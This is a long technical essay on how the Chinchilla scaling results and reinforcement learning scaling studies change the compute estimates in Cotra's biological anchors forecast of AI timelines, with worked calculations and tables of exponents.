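Schaeffer, Levi and colleagues (2025), in *Evaluating the Robustness of Chinchilla Compute-Optimal Scaling*, found that the parameter counts in the Chinchilla paper do not match those a standard formula gives for the same models. The gap averages 7.4% and reaches 15.2%. When they refitted the scaling law with three versions of the counts, the best ratio of training tokens to parameters stayed near 20 each time.

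They then distorted the parameter counts on purpose. Multiplying every count by the same factor changed the best ratio but left it constant across compute budgets. Adding or subtracting the same number of parameters for every model made the ratio rise or fall with compute. Leaving out the embeddings is roughly this second kind of error, since it matters most for small models, which is why it distorted the 2020 exponent so much. The study is reassuring about the analysis, but it re-examines the old runs without adding an independent measurement.

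### How far the best ratio moves

The optimal number of tokens per parameter is hard to pin down because, for a fixed amount of compute, the loss changes little near the optimum. Halving Chinchilla's parameters and doubling its tokens would raise the ratio from 20 to 80, but by the refitted formula the loss would rise by only 0.005. Small errors in the measured losses can therefore shift the apparent optimum a long way. Besiroglu and colleagues found that for budgets of 10²⁶ FLOP or more, about what the trillion-parameter model needs, the data were consistent with ratios from 4 to 40.

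The fitting method also affects the results. *Problems with Chinchilla Approach 2* (Czech, Xu and colleagues, 2026) examines the parabola method, which Meta, DeepSeek, Microsoft and others have used. When α and β differ, the loss curve is lopsided, so the parabola's minimum is in the wrong place. It is off by the same factor at every compute budget, so the estimated scaling exponent is correct but the level is wrong. With clean data and Chinchilla's constants, the error is at most a few per cent.

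The parabola method can do worse in real experiments. For Meta's Llama 3, whose largest version has 405 billion parameters, it gives a recommended token count about 60% higher than a direct fit of the loss formula does. Most of the gap came from compute budgets where the model sizes Meta tried were not centred on the best size. When Czech and colleagues removed those budgets, the gap nearly vanished.

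They estimate that following the parabola would have wasted 6.5% of Llama 3's training compute, which a developer could tolerate. The error matters more for the biological anchors forecast because it fixes the number of parameters in advance. At an equal budget, training on 60% more tokens requires a model five-eighths the size, so the number of tokens per parameter rises by a factor of about 2.6. If the model size is fixed instead, compute would rise by roughly the same factor.

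The Chinese company DeepSeek reported in 2024 that models need fewer tokens when trained on better text, after finding a compute exponent of 0.578 on OpenWebText2, which it considered a high-quality collection. That corresponds to a data exponent of 0.73. Porian and colleagues got a compute exponent of 0.52 on the same collection, much closer to the Chinchilla value. They suspect that DeepSeek's models went through this fairly small collection more than once.

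Better text saves compute. *Language Models Improve When Pretraining Data Matches Target Tasks* (2025) reports training over 500 models with budgets of 10¹⁹ to 10²² FLOP. Models trained on text chosen for its similarity to benchmark questions needed about a fifth of the compute to match models trained on unfiltered web text. Small budgets did best with only the top 3% of the text, and larger ones with up to 30%. Because the best selection changes with the budget, it is harder to separate the effects of text quality and budget size on the optimal ratio of training tokens to parameters.

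Model design may also affect the best ratio of tokens to parameters. A 2024 project called MiniCPM found that its models did best with more tokens per parameter than Chinchilla, and its researchers credited improvements in model design. Porian and colleagues doubt this, because their own models had most of the same improvements and their results were still close to the Chinchilla law.

The best ratio may also depend on what the model is for. *Optimal Sparsity of Mixture-of-Experts Language Models for Reasoning Tasks* (2025) studies models that use only some of their parameters on each token. On tests of memorised facts, scores kept improving as tokens per parameter fell. Accuracy on reasoning tests peaked at around 20 tokens per parameter and was lower on either side. The ratios from the scaling laws above all minimise average loss on text, which depends on both abilities.

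By 2026 researchers were treating 20 tokens per parameter as a convention. *Internal Data Repetition Destroys Language Models* (2026) uses it as a unit of training length, but warns that it came from a different kind of model, optimizer and data mix and may not be the best value for the models in the study. *How Model Growth, Recursion, and Boundary Operators Influence Scaling Exponents* (2026) defines its compute budgets with a ratio of 7 and fits the best ratio separately for each model design. The ratios developers use in practice don't show the optimum, because developers often over-train on purpose to get models that are cheaper to run. *Latent Feedback Is a Compute and Data Amplifier* (2026) puts the median ratio at about 210 for ordinary models of 10 to 100 billion parameters.

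### Which is firmer, the exponent or the ratio?

The evidence for the exponent is more consistent. The first two Chinchilla methods, the corrected third, the runs on web text and code, and Porian and colleagues' two collections all give a data exponent between about 0.9 and 1.05. Google's PaLM 2 team also found that data and parameters should grow at roughly the same rate. Meta's figures for Llama 3 imply a somewhat higher exponent, 1.16, and the main low result is DeepSeek's on OpenWebText2. Two theoretical studies of simplified models arrive at a compute exponent of exactly 0.5, so the number may reflect more than the practices of a few laboratories.

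The optimal ratio of training tokens to parameters varies more with the training recipe. Decent experiments support values from about 14 to 25, and 20 is a reasonable middle figure for the kind of model DeepMind was training in 2022.

Although the exponent is firmer, its uncertainty still matters because Cotra's model has 300 times as many parameters as the trillion-parameter model in the table. Over that range, an exponent of 1.16 gives about four times as much data as one of 0.9, a wider spread than between ratios of 14 and 25. The models used for the Chinchilla fits had at most 16 billion parameters, and Cotra's has nearly 20,000 times as many.

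## How much more compute do the neural network anchors need under the new rule?

Two estimates of the increase, both from 2022, differ by a factor of about 30. Jacob Hilton changed only the exponent and got a tenfold increase. Lukas Finnveden also changed the level and got an increase of about 300 times. Both did the arithmetic correctly, but they disagree about how much data the old rule required, and Cotra's report is unclear on that.

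### Hilton's and Finnveden's recalculations

In a comment under nostalgebraist's post on the Chinchilla paper, Hilton supposes that the transformative model is 100,000 times larger than current ones. It would then need 10,000 times as much data as current models if data grows as N^0.8, or 100,000 times as much if data grows in proportion to N. Because the model is the same size in both cases, the tenfold increase in data means a tenfold increase in compute. Hilton thought this would push the forecast back by "a few years", to the extent that someone relies on the neural network anchors.

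This calculation assumes that the old and new rules agree for current models and diverge for larger ones. The new rule then multiplies the compute needed by R^0.2, where R is the ratio of the future model's size to the size at which the rules agree. If they agree at GPT-3's 175 billion parameters, Cotra's model with 3 × 10¹⁴ parameters is about 1,700 times larger and needs only 4.4 times as much compute as under the old rule. For the increase to reach Hilton's factor of ten, the rules would have to agree at 3 billion parameters. That is close to the size of the largest models Kaplan and colleagues trained, so ten is a reasonable estimate of the effect of the exponent alone.

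Finnveden reran the replica of Cotra's model with two changes. The first raised the exponent's mean from 0.8 to 1 and reduced its standard deviation from 0.2 to 0.1. Finnveden narrowed the spread because 1 is a more natural number and other evidence already supported it. The second change raised the median amount of data for a trillion-parameter model from 160 billion data points to 21.2 trillion, the figure in the Chinchilla paper's main table.

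With both changes, the median compute requirement rose by about 2.5 orders of magnitude, a factor of roughly 300. The 5th percentile rose by about 2 orders of magnitude and the 95th by about 3.5.

### A worked example at 300 trillion parameters

The replica draws its inputs from distributions, which makes it hard to see what each change did. A single model with Cotra's median of 3 × 10¹⁴ parameters is easier to follow. That is 300 times a trillion, so each rule's figure for a trillion parameters can be scaled up to this size.

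1. Under the old rule, D = 1.6 × 10¹¹ × 300^0.8. Since 300^0.8 is about 96, that gives 1.5 × 10¹³ data points, or one for every 20 parameters.
2. Under the new rule, D = 2.12 × 10¹³ × 300, which gives 6.4 × 10¹⁵ data points, or 21 per parameter.
3. The new figure is about 420 times the old one, an increase of 2.6 orders of magnitude.

To separate the two changes, make them one at a time:

| Change | Multiplies data by | Orders of magnitude |
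|---|---|---|
| Higher level at a trillion parameters | 134 | 2.1 |
| Exponent of 1 in place of 0.8 | 3.1 | 0.5 |
| Both | 420 | 2.6 |

The change in the scaling rule's level accounts for about four fifths of the increase in compute, though discussion of the Chinchilla results and biological anchors has mostly been about the exponent.

The split between level and exponent depends on comparing the levels at a trillion parameters, though the total does not. At a billion parameters, the replica requires 0.6 billion data points and the new rule requires 21 billion, so the level would account for 1.5 orders of magnitude and the exponent for 1.1.

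Using the corrected fit by Besiroglu and colleagues would change the answer by less than a factor of two. That fit gives about 16 trillion tokens at a trillion parameters, with tokens growing as the number of parameters to the power 0.95. At 300 trillion parameters it calls for 3.6 × 10¹⁵ tokens, which would make the increase in compute about 240 times instead of 420.

### The old starting point

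The larger uncertainty is about the old rule. The formula in Cotra's video-game example gives 43 times as much data as the replica, and the new rule gives only ten times more than that formula. This tenfold increase matches Hilton's figure by coincidence, because half of it (in orders of magnitude) comes from the level at a trillion parameters and half from the exponent.

So the neural network anchors need either one or two and a half orders of magnitude more compute, depending on which level Cotra used. In discussing the genome anchor, she considers a model with as many parameters as the mouse genome has bytes, and assumes it needs "about one" data point per parameter. A few pages earlier, her video-game example implies 22 data points per parameter for a model with 3 billion parameters. These figures cannot both come from the same central rule, because at an exponent of 0.8 the genome-sized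 model, which is smaller, should need slightly more data per parameter.

The median for the genome anchor is more informative, because it is a published output of Cotra's model. It is 3 × 10³³ FLOP, for a model that uses 10¹⁶ FLOP per subjective second and has a horizon of about five years. Dividing the total by the compute per data point gives roughly 1.9 billion data points for 750 million parameters. At that size, the replica gives 0.5 billion and the video-game formula gives 21 billion, so Cotra's model seems to lie between the two, nearer to the replica. If it also requires four times as many data points as the replica at 300 trillion parameters, the new rule would raise the data requirement by about a hundredfold. That is a guess from a rounded median, but it suggests that Finnveden's result is more accurate than a factor of ten.

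### Training compute for each anchor

The Chinchilla results do not change F or H in Cotra's formula, C = F × H × D, so each neural network anchor rises by the same factor as D. The table starts from her 2020 medians. The third column uses the level in her video-game example, and the fourth uses the replica's level and Finnveden's 2.5 orders of magnitude.

| Anchor | 2020 median (FLOP) | New median, higher old level | New median, replica's old level |
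|---|---|---|---|
| Short horizon | 10³¹ | 10³² | 3 × 10³³ |
| Medium horizon | 3 × 10³⁴ | 3 × 10³⁵ | 10³⁷ |
| Long horizon | 10³⁸ | 10³⁹ | 3 × 10⁴⁰ |
| Genome | 3 × 10³³ | 2 × 10³³ | 10³⁵ |

Each of Cotra's three horizon ranges covers three orders of magnitude, so an increase of 2.5 orders moves each anchor most of the way to the next one up. In the last column, the short-horizon anchor matches the genome anchor's old median, and the long-horizon anchor comes within about a factor of three of the evolution anchor.

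The genome row differs because its model is so small. The model has only 750 million parameters, far below the trillion-parameter reference point, and a steeper exponent lowers the data requirement for models below that point. Starting from the replica, the higher level adds 2.1 orders of magnitude and the steeper exponent subtracts 0.6, for a net increase of about 30 times. Starting from the video-game formula, the requirement falls slightly.

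Training an ordinary language model with 3 × 10¹⁴ parameters on 6.4 × 10¹⁵ tokens, in line with the Chinchilla law, takes about 10³¹ FLOP (6 × parameters × tokens). This happens to match Cotra's old median for the short horizon. Her new short-horizon figure is hundreds of times higher, mainly because she counts about 32 seconds of experience, or roughly a hundred words, as one data point, while a language model's data point is a single token.

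### Why the percentiles moved by different amounts

Finnveden's 95th percentile rose by 3.5 orders of magnitude and the 5th by only 2. Most of this probably comes from uncertainty about the size of the model. The increase in data at any given size is 134 × (N / 10¹²)^0.2, so larger models are hit harder:

- 10¹³ parameters: 210 times more data
- 3 × 10¹⁴ parameters: 420 times
- 10¹⁷ parameters: 1,300 times

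The high end of the compute distribution consists largely of cases where the model is very big, and the low end of cases where it is small. A larger exponent therefore widens the distribution as well as shifting it up.

Finnveden's narrower spread for the exponent has a small effect in the opposite direction, because it makes extreme exponents rarer at both ends. For a model with 3 × 10¹⁴ parameters, uncertainty about the exponent now contributes a quarter of an order of magnitude to the spread in D, down from half. Uncertainty about the level contributes one and a half orders of magnitude.

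In Cotra's own model, the low end would also rise less because she already adjusts against very small training runs. She rules out any requirement below 10²³ FLOP, about what DeepMind used to train AlphaStar, and lowers the probability of requirements between 10²³ and 10²⁷ FLOP. This removed about 10% of the short-horizon distribution and pushed the rest upward. If the new data rule had already moved the distribution up, this adjustment would remove less of it.

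### How far the old prior had allowed for this

Cotra's prior is broad, which is why nostalgebraist played down the Chinchilla results. It does cover the new exponent, but if the replica is accurate, it covers the new level of data required less well. That level rises from 160 billion to 21.2 trillion data points, or 2.1 orders of magnitude, against a standard deviation of 1.5. For a model of 3 × 10¹⁴ parameters, the uncertainties in exponent and level combine to a standard deviation of about 1.6 orders, and the new central figure is 2.6 orders above the old one. The old prior gave only about a 5% chance to a data requirement that high. If it had started from the video-game formula with the same spread, the chance would have been about 26%.

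Cotra's wording fits the second number better. One reason she gives that even the long-horizon anchor might be too low is that training might need an amount of data "orders of magnitude larger than ten data points per parameter". Twenty-one is only about twice ten, so she evidently did not consider such a figure outlandish.

A broad prior softens the change in a second way, whichever level is right. The forecast for a given year is the share of the compute distribution that someone could afford by then. Suppose an anchor's distribution has a standard deviation of four orders of magnitude, and half of it is affordable in some year. Raising the requirement by 2.5 orders cuts the affordable share to 27%. If the standard deviation were one order, the same increase would cut it to less than 1%. Cotra's distributions are much nearer to the first case. Her plausible model sizes run from 10¹³ to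 10¹⁷ parameters, and a larger model needs both more compute per data point and more data points. Even without the horizon, that spreads the total over seven or eight orders of magnitude.

### What the increase means in years

The delay from a higher compute requirement depends on how fast effective compute grows. Effective compute is the physical compute a developer can afford, multiplied by the gain from better algorithms. The delay in years is the increase in the requirement, measured in orders of magnitude, divided by the base-10 logarithm of effective compute's yearly growth factor.

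In his 2026 review for Astral Codex Ten, Scott Alexander writes that Cotra expected effective compute to grow 3.6-fold a year, but that it grew 10.7-fold because each year developers had 3.6 times more physical compute and used it three times more efficiently. An increase of 2.5 orders of magnitude takes 4.5 years at the rate Cotra expected and 2.4 years at the rate Alexander reports.

However, 3.6 seems too high for most of the period Cotra was forecasting, although it fits the years up to 2025. According to *Who's right about inputs to the biological anchors model?*, a post comparing her assumptions with other forecasters', she had spending on the largest training run rise from $20 million at the end of 2020 to $1 billion in 2025. Her trends are slower after that. The rates for prices, spending and algorithms in Epoch AI's summary multiply to growth of about 2.5-fold a year.

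Growth then slows again because Cotra caps these trends. Spending that starts at $1 billion in 2025 and doubles every two years reaches 1% of American GDP in the early 2040s, then grows only as fast as the economy, at about 3% a year. She also caps algorithmic improvement, at a factor of a thousand for the medium-horizon anchor. If better algorithms halve the compute needed every two years from 2020, they reach that cap around 2040. Once both caps apply, effective compute grows by about 36% a year, mostly because the price of compute keeps falling.

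| Yearly growth in effective compute | Delay from a tenfold increase | Delay from 2.5 orders of magnitude |
|---|---|---|
| 10.7-fold (measured) | 1.0 year | 2.4 years |
| 3.6-fold (Cotra's assumption, per Alexander) | 1.8 years | 4.5 years |
| 2.5-fold (her trends after 2025) | 2.5 years | 6.3 years |
| 1.36-fold (after both ceilings bind) | 7.5 years | 19 years |

Hilton's "few years" is about right for a tenfold increase in the 2020s or 2030s. The last row matters because Cotra's central estimates fall late. If we accept her trends, with 10¹⁷ FLOP per dollar in 2020, the medium-horizon anchor's old median of 3 × 10³⁴ FLOP becomes affordable in about 2044 and the new figure of 10³⁷ in the early 2060s. The short-horizon anchor is delayed less, by eight or nine years, because much of the gap between its old and new requirements is covered while spending is still growing quickly.

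Actual growth has been so much faster that the top row is a better guide to the near future. But that rate can't last indefinitely, because part of it comes from developers spending more each year, and the economy limits how far spending can rise. For a target as distant as 10³⁷ FLOP, 2.4 years is best treated as a minimum.

### The effect on the whole forecast

A quarter of the weight in Cotra's forecast does not depend on the data rule. The neural network anchors have 65% of the weight and the genome anchor has 10%, so the weighted average increase is 0.65 × 2.5 + 0.10 × 1.5, or about 1.8 orders of magnitude. The median of the combined distribution moves slightly more, by perhaps two orders of magnitude, because the lifetime and evolution anchors are far out on either side and have little effect on it. If the old level was the one in the video-game formula, the median moves by only about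 0.7 orders of magnitude.

*A comment on Ajeya Cotra's draft report on AI timelines* points out that Cotra's combined distribution spans more than 20 orders of magnitude, so an increase of two is relatively small. It would move the median date by about two years at the measured rate of growth, or by three and a half years at 3.6-fold annual growth. An increase of 0.7 orders of magnitude would move it by roughly a year or less.

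Cotra's original model would shift more, because its median of 2052 falls in the period when she expects growth to have slowed. Effective compute is then growing by 36% to 60% a year, depending on which algorithmic limits have been reached, so two more orders of magnitude take about 10 to 15 years. Her published probabilities also rise slowly in this period, from about 47% by 2050 to 78% by 2100. So "a few years" understates the new rule's effect on the 2020 model as she wrote it, though it is a reasonable description of the effect on a version with realistic growth.

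Other inputs can move the date further. In the discussion under *Who's right about inputs to the biological anchors model?*, the post's author notes that Cotra's median moves from about 2050 to about 2090 if one keeps her compute requirements but takes hardware prices, spending and algorithmic progress from the Existential Risk Persuasion Tournament, a 2022 forecasting contest. A commenter replies that the compute requirements matter most, and that replacing Cotra's distribution with one they find reasonable moves the median to about 2030. The compute requirements can matter most even if the rule for data matters less than the other inputs, since replacing the whole distribution is a far bigger change than correcting that rule.

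## Does the same data rule hold for tasks other than predicting text?

Hilton and Finnveden both took a rule measured on text and applied it to a model that would have to do much more than predict text. Most of the training schemes Cotra sketches for such a model include reinforcement learning, in which a model acts in an environment, such as a game, and training adjusts its parameters to increase its reward.

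Experiments on video games give data exponents scattered around 1, the Chinchilla value, with individual results ranging from 0.3 to 1.5. Much of that scatter seems to come from how researchers measure the exponent. The amount of data a model of a given size needs differs far more between tasks, by factors of thousands.

### One rule and a multiplier

Cotra uses the same K and the same exponent for every task, so in her formula writing code, answering a customer's phone call and tying knots in a factory differ only in their effective horizon length, H. If that is right, a log-log plot of training compute against model size should show parallel lines for different tasks. A task with an H a hundred times larger would need a hundred times as much compute at every model size.

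H is hard to set even for one task, because most tasks mix skills with different horizons. A StarCraft player uses reflexes constantly, tactics several times a game, and a strategy whose results only show at the end. Cotra had heard several views on how to average these horizons. Some people expect prediction, which gives feedback at every step, to teach nearly everything, which would keep H short. Others think some fixed share of the data must come from the longest tasks. If 1% of the data points last a year each, H is at least three and a half days.

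A third view is that longer-horizon skills get less of the data. Suppose a fraction q of the data goes to skills with a one-second horizon, a fraction q of what remains goes to skills with a ten-second horizon, and so on up to a billion seconds. Cotra calculates that H is about 15 minutes if q is 0.8 and 4.4 years if q is 0.2. These values of q represent different guesses about how well short-horizon skills transfer to long-horizon ones, and the compute they imply differs by a factor of 150,000.

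She also gives a reason why a long task might have a short H. Suppose an agent has to learn to control a complicated body, with feedback at every step, and also to walk left, which earns a reward only after 10,000 steps. Learning to control the body takes a great many examples, while learning to keep going left takes very few. If one data point in 10,000 has the long horizon, the average horizon is about two steps.

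Learning theory offers some support for a data exponent of 1. *Revisiting the Horizon Length Hypothesis*, a post on this part of the forecast, mentions results for two-layer networks and other simple cases in which the scaling exponents for data and for parameters are both ½. The data exponent is the ratio of those two exponents, so in these cases it is 1. The post adds that people dispute how far classical learning theory applies to deep learning, so measurements matter more.

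### Measuring progress without a loss

Loss is a convenient score for text models because it falls smoothly as they grow. Games often have no score that changes this smoothly. In StarPilot, a side-scrolling shooter, the agent earns one point for each enemy it destroys and ten for finishing the level. It needs some skill at aiming and dodging to average 5 or 10 points, but little more to average 15 or 20. A plot of score against compute therefore has bends caused by the game's design.

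Jacob Hilton, Jie Tang and John Schulman of OpenAI found a way round this in *Scaling laws for single-agent reinforcement learning*. They replaced the score with the least compute that any model in the same family needs to reach it. If the cheapest route to an average score of 15 costs 10¹⁶ FLOP, then every agent that scores 15 has an "intrinsic performance" of 10¹⁶, whatever its own training cost. They found that this quantity, I, fits a formula much like the one for text:

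I^(−k) = (N₀ / N)^α + (D₀ / D)^β

N is the number of parameters, and D is the number of steps the agent takes in the environment. The other letters are fitted constants. As in the Chinchilla formula, the data exponent is α / β.

They trained agents on three games from the Procgen collection (CoinRun, StarPilot and FruitBot), each in an easy and a hard mode, for 200 million steps. They made the networks wider in some runs and deeper in others. They also trained agents on a one-against-one version of Dota 2, for 14 to 83 billion steps, and on a toy task of labelling handwritten digits from the standard MNIST collection.

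Some games do have a natural score. Andy Jones (2021) studied the board game Hex, and Oren Neumann and Claudius Gros (2022) studied Connect Four and Pentago. They all measured playing strength with Elo ratings, which chess players also use, and found that strength follows a power law in training compute within a certain range.

### The measured exponents

The table converts each compute exponent, a, to a data exponent, x, with x = (1 − a) / a. Where a cell has two figures, they are for the easy and hard modes. The image figure is from a 2020 study by Tom Henighan and colleagues, as Hilton and colleagues report it. The last two rows are from *An Empirical Study of Reinforcement Learning Scaling Laws* (Zheng, Lyle and colleagues, 2026).

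| Task | Study | Compute exponent | Data exponent |
|---|---|---|---|
| Text | Kaplan and colleagues | 0.73 | 0.37 |
| Text | Hoffmann and colleagues | 0.50 | 1.0 |
| Images, 32 × 32 pixels | Henighan and colleagues | 0.65 | 0.54 |
| CoinRun, wider networks | Hilton and colleagues | 0.46, 0.43 | 1.17, 1.32 |
| CoinRun, deeper networks | Hilton and colleagues | 0.57, 0.63 | 0.75, 0.58 |
| StarPilot, wider networks | Hilton and colleagues | 0.65, 0.54 | 0.53, 0.85 |
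| StarPilot, deeper networks | Hilton and colleagues | 0.51, 0.50 | 0.97, 1.00 |
| FruitBot, wider networks | Hilton and colleagues | 0.40, 0.42 | 1.50, 1.38 |
| FruitBot, deeper networks | Hilton and colleagues | 0.51, 0.54 | 0.96, 0.87 |
| Dota 2 | Hilton and colleagues | 0.76 | 0.31 |
| Digits, horizon of 1 step | Hilton and colleagues | 0.80 | 0.25 |
| Digits, horizon of 256 steps | Hilton and colleagues | 0.66 | 0.53 |
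| StarPilot, wider networks | Zheng and colleagues | 0.44 | 1.27 |
| Craftax, wider networks | Zheng and colleagues | 0.43 | 1.33 |

The twelve Procgen compute exponents average 0.51, which corresponds to a data exponent of about 0.95. That is close to the Chinchilla value, but the individual fits vary widely.

The exponents depend more on how the network grows than on which game it plays. In CoinRun's hard mode, the data exponent is 1.32 if networks get wider and 0.58 if they get deeper. By comparison, the four compute exponents for each game average 0.52 for CoinRun, 0.55 for StarPilot and 0.47 for FruitBot. The parameter counts for the depth runs have a problem like the one in Kaplan and colleagues' work, because they leave out the last layer, which holds about 90% of the parameters in the shallowest network and 16% in the deepest.

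The data exponent also depends on how performance is scored. CoinRun agents either get the coin or they don't, so Hilton and colleagues could also fit their formula to the ratio of failures to successes. With that score, and without the data from early in training, the data exponents for wider networks drop from 1.17 to 0.89 in easy mode and from 1.32 to 1.07 in hard mode.

Dota 2 looks like the real exception, with a data exponent of 0.31, but there are reasons to doubt it. The team ran each network only once. They also left the embedding layer out of the parameter count, and their smallest network had just 512 parameters without it. Leaving out embeddings pushed Kaplan and colleagues' compute exponent too high, and it would push Dota 2's in the same direction by an unknown amount.

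Jared Kaplan co-wrote both the 2020 image study and the 2020 text study, and according to Hilton's team, both measured the exponent less carefully than Hoffmann and colleagues did. The 0.65 for images is therefore probably too high, like the 0.73 for text, though not necessarily by as much.

Hilton's team also warns against drawing conclusions that depend on the exact values of its exponents. It used snapshots from different points in the same training runs, although separate runs for each compute budget would have been better. The team says careful measurement might give a compute exponent of about 0.5 in every domain, but that its own results are inconclusive on this.

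### StarPilot measured again

Zheng and colleagues, at Google DeepMind, fixed several of these problems. They first searched for the best batch size and learning rate at budgets from 10¹⁴ to 10¹⁷ FLOP and fitted trends to those values. Then, at each of six budgets from 10¹⁵ to 10¹⁸ FLOP, they trained networks of several widths, repeating each width ten times with different random seeds. They gave each agent an Elo rating from simulated tournaments, in which all agents played the same set of levels and the higher score on a level counted as a win. They then fitted a parabola at each budget to find the best network size, as Hoffmann and colleagues had done for text.

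The data exponents were 1.27 for StarPilot and 1.33 for Craftax, an open-ended game in which the agent fights enemies and descends through dungeon levels. The researchers also tested their predictions, which most studies of this kind don't do. They used only budgets up to 10¹⁷ FLOP to predict the best model size at 10¹⁸ FLOP, and their predictions were 3% too high for Craftax and 31% too high for StarPilot. Since the best size for StarPilot grew more slowly than predicted, its data exponent is, if anything, a little above 1.27.

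They then trained a Craftax agent with 10¹⁹ FLOP, at the size given by their scaling law. It scored 54.0%, compared with 20.6% for the previous best published result. But it used 135 billion frames, compared with 4 billion for the older agent, so the result doesn't show that the agent can learn from little data.

StarPilot now has five measured data exponents: 0.53, 0.85, 0.97, 1.00 and 1.27. Only the game's difficulty setting varies between them. Zheng and colleagues measure network size by compute per frame and Hilton's team measures it by parameter count, but the two grow almost proportionally in networks that only get wider. The difference in exponents must therefore come mainly from the learning algorithm, the tuning, the score and the fitting method. I trust the 2026 figure more than the older ones, but it covers only one algorithm, A2C, and fairly small training runs.

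Craftax also produced a result that no single power law can fit. A larger network beat a smaller one at 10¹⁴ FLOP, lost to it at 3 × 10¹⁴, and beat it again at 10¹⁵. The researchers think the agents were swapping one skill for another. An agent first learns to fight, because that is easier than getting into the dungeon, then learns to enter the dungeon, which earns more reward, and stops fighting. Replacing a skill doesn't require more capacity, so the smaller network benefits from seeing more frames for the same compute. A text model has to keep what it has learned while learning more, which is one reason to expect its scaling to be smoother. Zheng and colleagues doubt that one scaling law covers every environment.

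All these agents started from scratch. Researchers now also use reinforcement learning to improve pretrained language models, and several groups published scaling studies of this in 2026. According to Zheng and colleagues, those studies focus on quantities specific to that setting, such as how many attempts the model makes at each prompt and how often it passes. These quantities don't convert directly into a data exponent.

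### Does a longer horizon change the exponent?

Cotra's formula assumes that a longer horizon multiplies the data needed but doesn't change the exponent. Hilton and colleagues tested this with the digit task because they could change its horizon without changing anything else.

The agent sees a digit, names it, and gets a reward of 1 if it is right. The next digit is random, so nothing the agent does now affects later rewards. The researchers lengthened the learning algorithm's horizon to train the agent as if its answers could affect them. At a horizon of 1, the algorithm credits each answer only with its own reward. At a horizon of 256, it also credits the answer with a fading share of later rewards, which are pure noise.

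The amount of noise follows from a short calculation, where h is the horizon and r is the reward for one step:

1. A reward that comes n steps later counts with weight g^n, where g = (h − 1) / (h + 1).
2. The later rewards add noise with variance (g² + g⁴ + g⁶ + …) × Var(r), which is g² / (1 − g²) × Var(r).
3. Substituting for g gives ¼ × (h + 1/h − 2) × Var(r). This is zero when h is 1, and close to h/4 × Var(r) when h is large.
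4. Each parameter update also has noise from the task itself, which does not depend on h. Averaging over c times as many samples divides the variance by c, so the number of samples needed is roughly a fixed amount plus an amount proportional to h.

Suppose, with invented numbers, that the fixed part is 10 million samples and each step of horizon adds 100,000. Lengthening the horizon from 1 step to 10 raises the total by only about 9%, from 10.1 million to 11 million. Lengthening it from 1,000 steps to 10,000 raises the total about ninefold, from 110 million to 1.01 billion. The total is roughly proportional to the horizon only when the fixed part is negligible.

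The results mostly matched the prediction. The team counted the steps each network took to reach 99% accuracy at horizons from 1 to 256. The count was roughly a fixed number of steps plus an amount proportional to the horizon. The fit was worse for short horizons and for large networks.

The fitted curves also show that lengthening the horizon had only a mild effect. Raising it from 1 to 256 increases the compute-optimal training budget about fivefold for a network with a million parameters and roughly doubles it for one with 62,000. If data grew in proportion to the horizon, both budgets would have increased 256-fold.

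Whether the exponent stayed constant is less clear. As the table shows, the fitted data exponent rose from 0.25 at the short horizon to 0.53 at the long one. Hilton's team attributes this to a measurement problem: at long horizons, the larger networks had not trained long enough to reach the best use of their compute, so the curves there are extrapolations. This explanation is plausible, and the noise calculation supports it at long horizons, but the team did not rerun those cases with enough training to check. If the whole rise were real, making a model a thousand times larger would increase its data requirement by a factor about seven times greater at the long horizon than at the short one.

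The digit task also leaves out much of what makes long tasks hard. The agent gets a reward after every answer and never has to explore to find one. According to a reply under *the effect of horizon length on scaling laws*, a forum post about the study, the fixed part of the data requirement makes compute requirements lower than they would be if data were proportional to the horizon, but rare rewards could raise them again. The reply adds that the study might lead someone to put more weight on the neural network anchors, since it found power laws in reinforcement learning with exponents similar to those for text. This could move the biological anchors forecast in either direction.

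The horizon could also affect the exponent if it grows during training. Hilton's team speculates that it does, because an agent first learns skills with quick feedback and then moves on to those with slower feedback. Larger models train for longer, so they would spend more of their training on the slow-feedback skills, and their data needs would grow faster than a fixed H implies. *Revisiting the Horizon Length Hypothesis* suggests that a more realistic test would train on one concrete task with several methods or with rewards at different horizons. The post concludes that it is currently quite hard to derive numerical predictions of training compute from horizon length.

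### How much data per parameter?

The lines for different tasks are far apart, whether or not they are parallel. According to Hilton and colleagues, a model of a given size needs about 2,000 times as much training on Dota 2 as on the digit task with a horizon of 1, although the two tasks have almost the same exponent. They also cite the 2020 image study, which found that 32 × 32 pixel images took about 20 times as much training as text.

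Their fitted curves imply that a network with a million parameters should train on about 20 images per parameter in the digit task, about 220 frames per parameter in StarPilot's hard mode, and about 140,000 steps per parameter in Dota 2. (Dota 2 needs 7,000 times as much data as the digit task by this count, not 2,000, because the digit networks used three times as much compute per parameter at each step.) The Chinchilla ratio of 20 tokens per parameter is specific to text, and its match with the digit task is a coincidence.

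So Cotra was right to include a large multiplier that varies by task. A 2,000-fold spread is about as wide as one of her three horizon ranges, but it comes from tasks that last minutes at most, while her longest horizons run to years.

Part of the spread may come from measuring size in parameters, since some networks use each parameter many times per input and others only once. In the Procgen experiments, the results for wide and deep networks came much closer together when Hilton's team measured size by the compute of one pass through the network. If compute per pass determines the data requirement, Cotra's uncertainty about compute per parameter, which covers two orders of magnitude, would no longer affect her estimate.

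Training a model on a game takes compute to run the game as well as the model. Hilton and colleagues include the environment's compute in their formula by treating it as extra parameters. They find that it is usually wasteful to train a model that takes much less compute to run than its environment. When the model takes much more compute than the environment, the exponent is the same as when the environment's compute is ignored. Cotra expects environments to take much less compute than the model, which seems a safe assumption for a simulated world and a model with 3 × 10¹⁴ parameters.

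Bigger networks still learn far less efficiently than people. Extrapolating the StarPilot curves suggests that an infinitely wide network would need half as many steps as the largest network trained to reach the same performance. To reach an average score of 20, it would need 18 million steps, about 10,000 times as many as a person. For Dota 2, the gap is a factor of 100 to 1,000. The StarPilot comparison is unfair because people already know how to see when they start playing, but both gaps fit Cotra's argument that a model would need a different kind of training to learn as efficiently as a person.

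### A range for the exponent

Some of the spread in the exponents is probably real. Among the wider networks, the easy and hard modes of the same Procgen game tend to have similar exponents, and FruitBot's data exponents are the highest in both modes. But StarPilot's exponents alone run from 0.53 to 1.27, most of the range in the table. Hilton's team also found that exponents depended mainly on whether the task was Procgen, Dota 2 or digits, and suspects this is because the experiments within each group shared so many details.

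A central value of 1 still looks right. The Procgen average is slightly below it, the more careful 2026 results are above it, and the very low values come from studies with known problems. Finnveden's standard deviation of 0.1 looks too narrow, because it would place the Craftax result of 1.33 more than three standard deviations from 1. Cotra's original 0.2 is better for a model that learns partly by reinforcement learning, and it puts most of the probability between 0.6 and 1.4.

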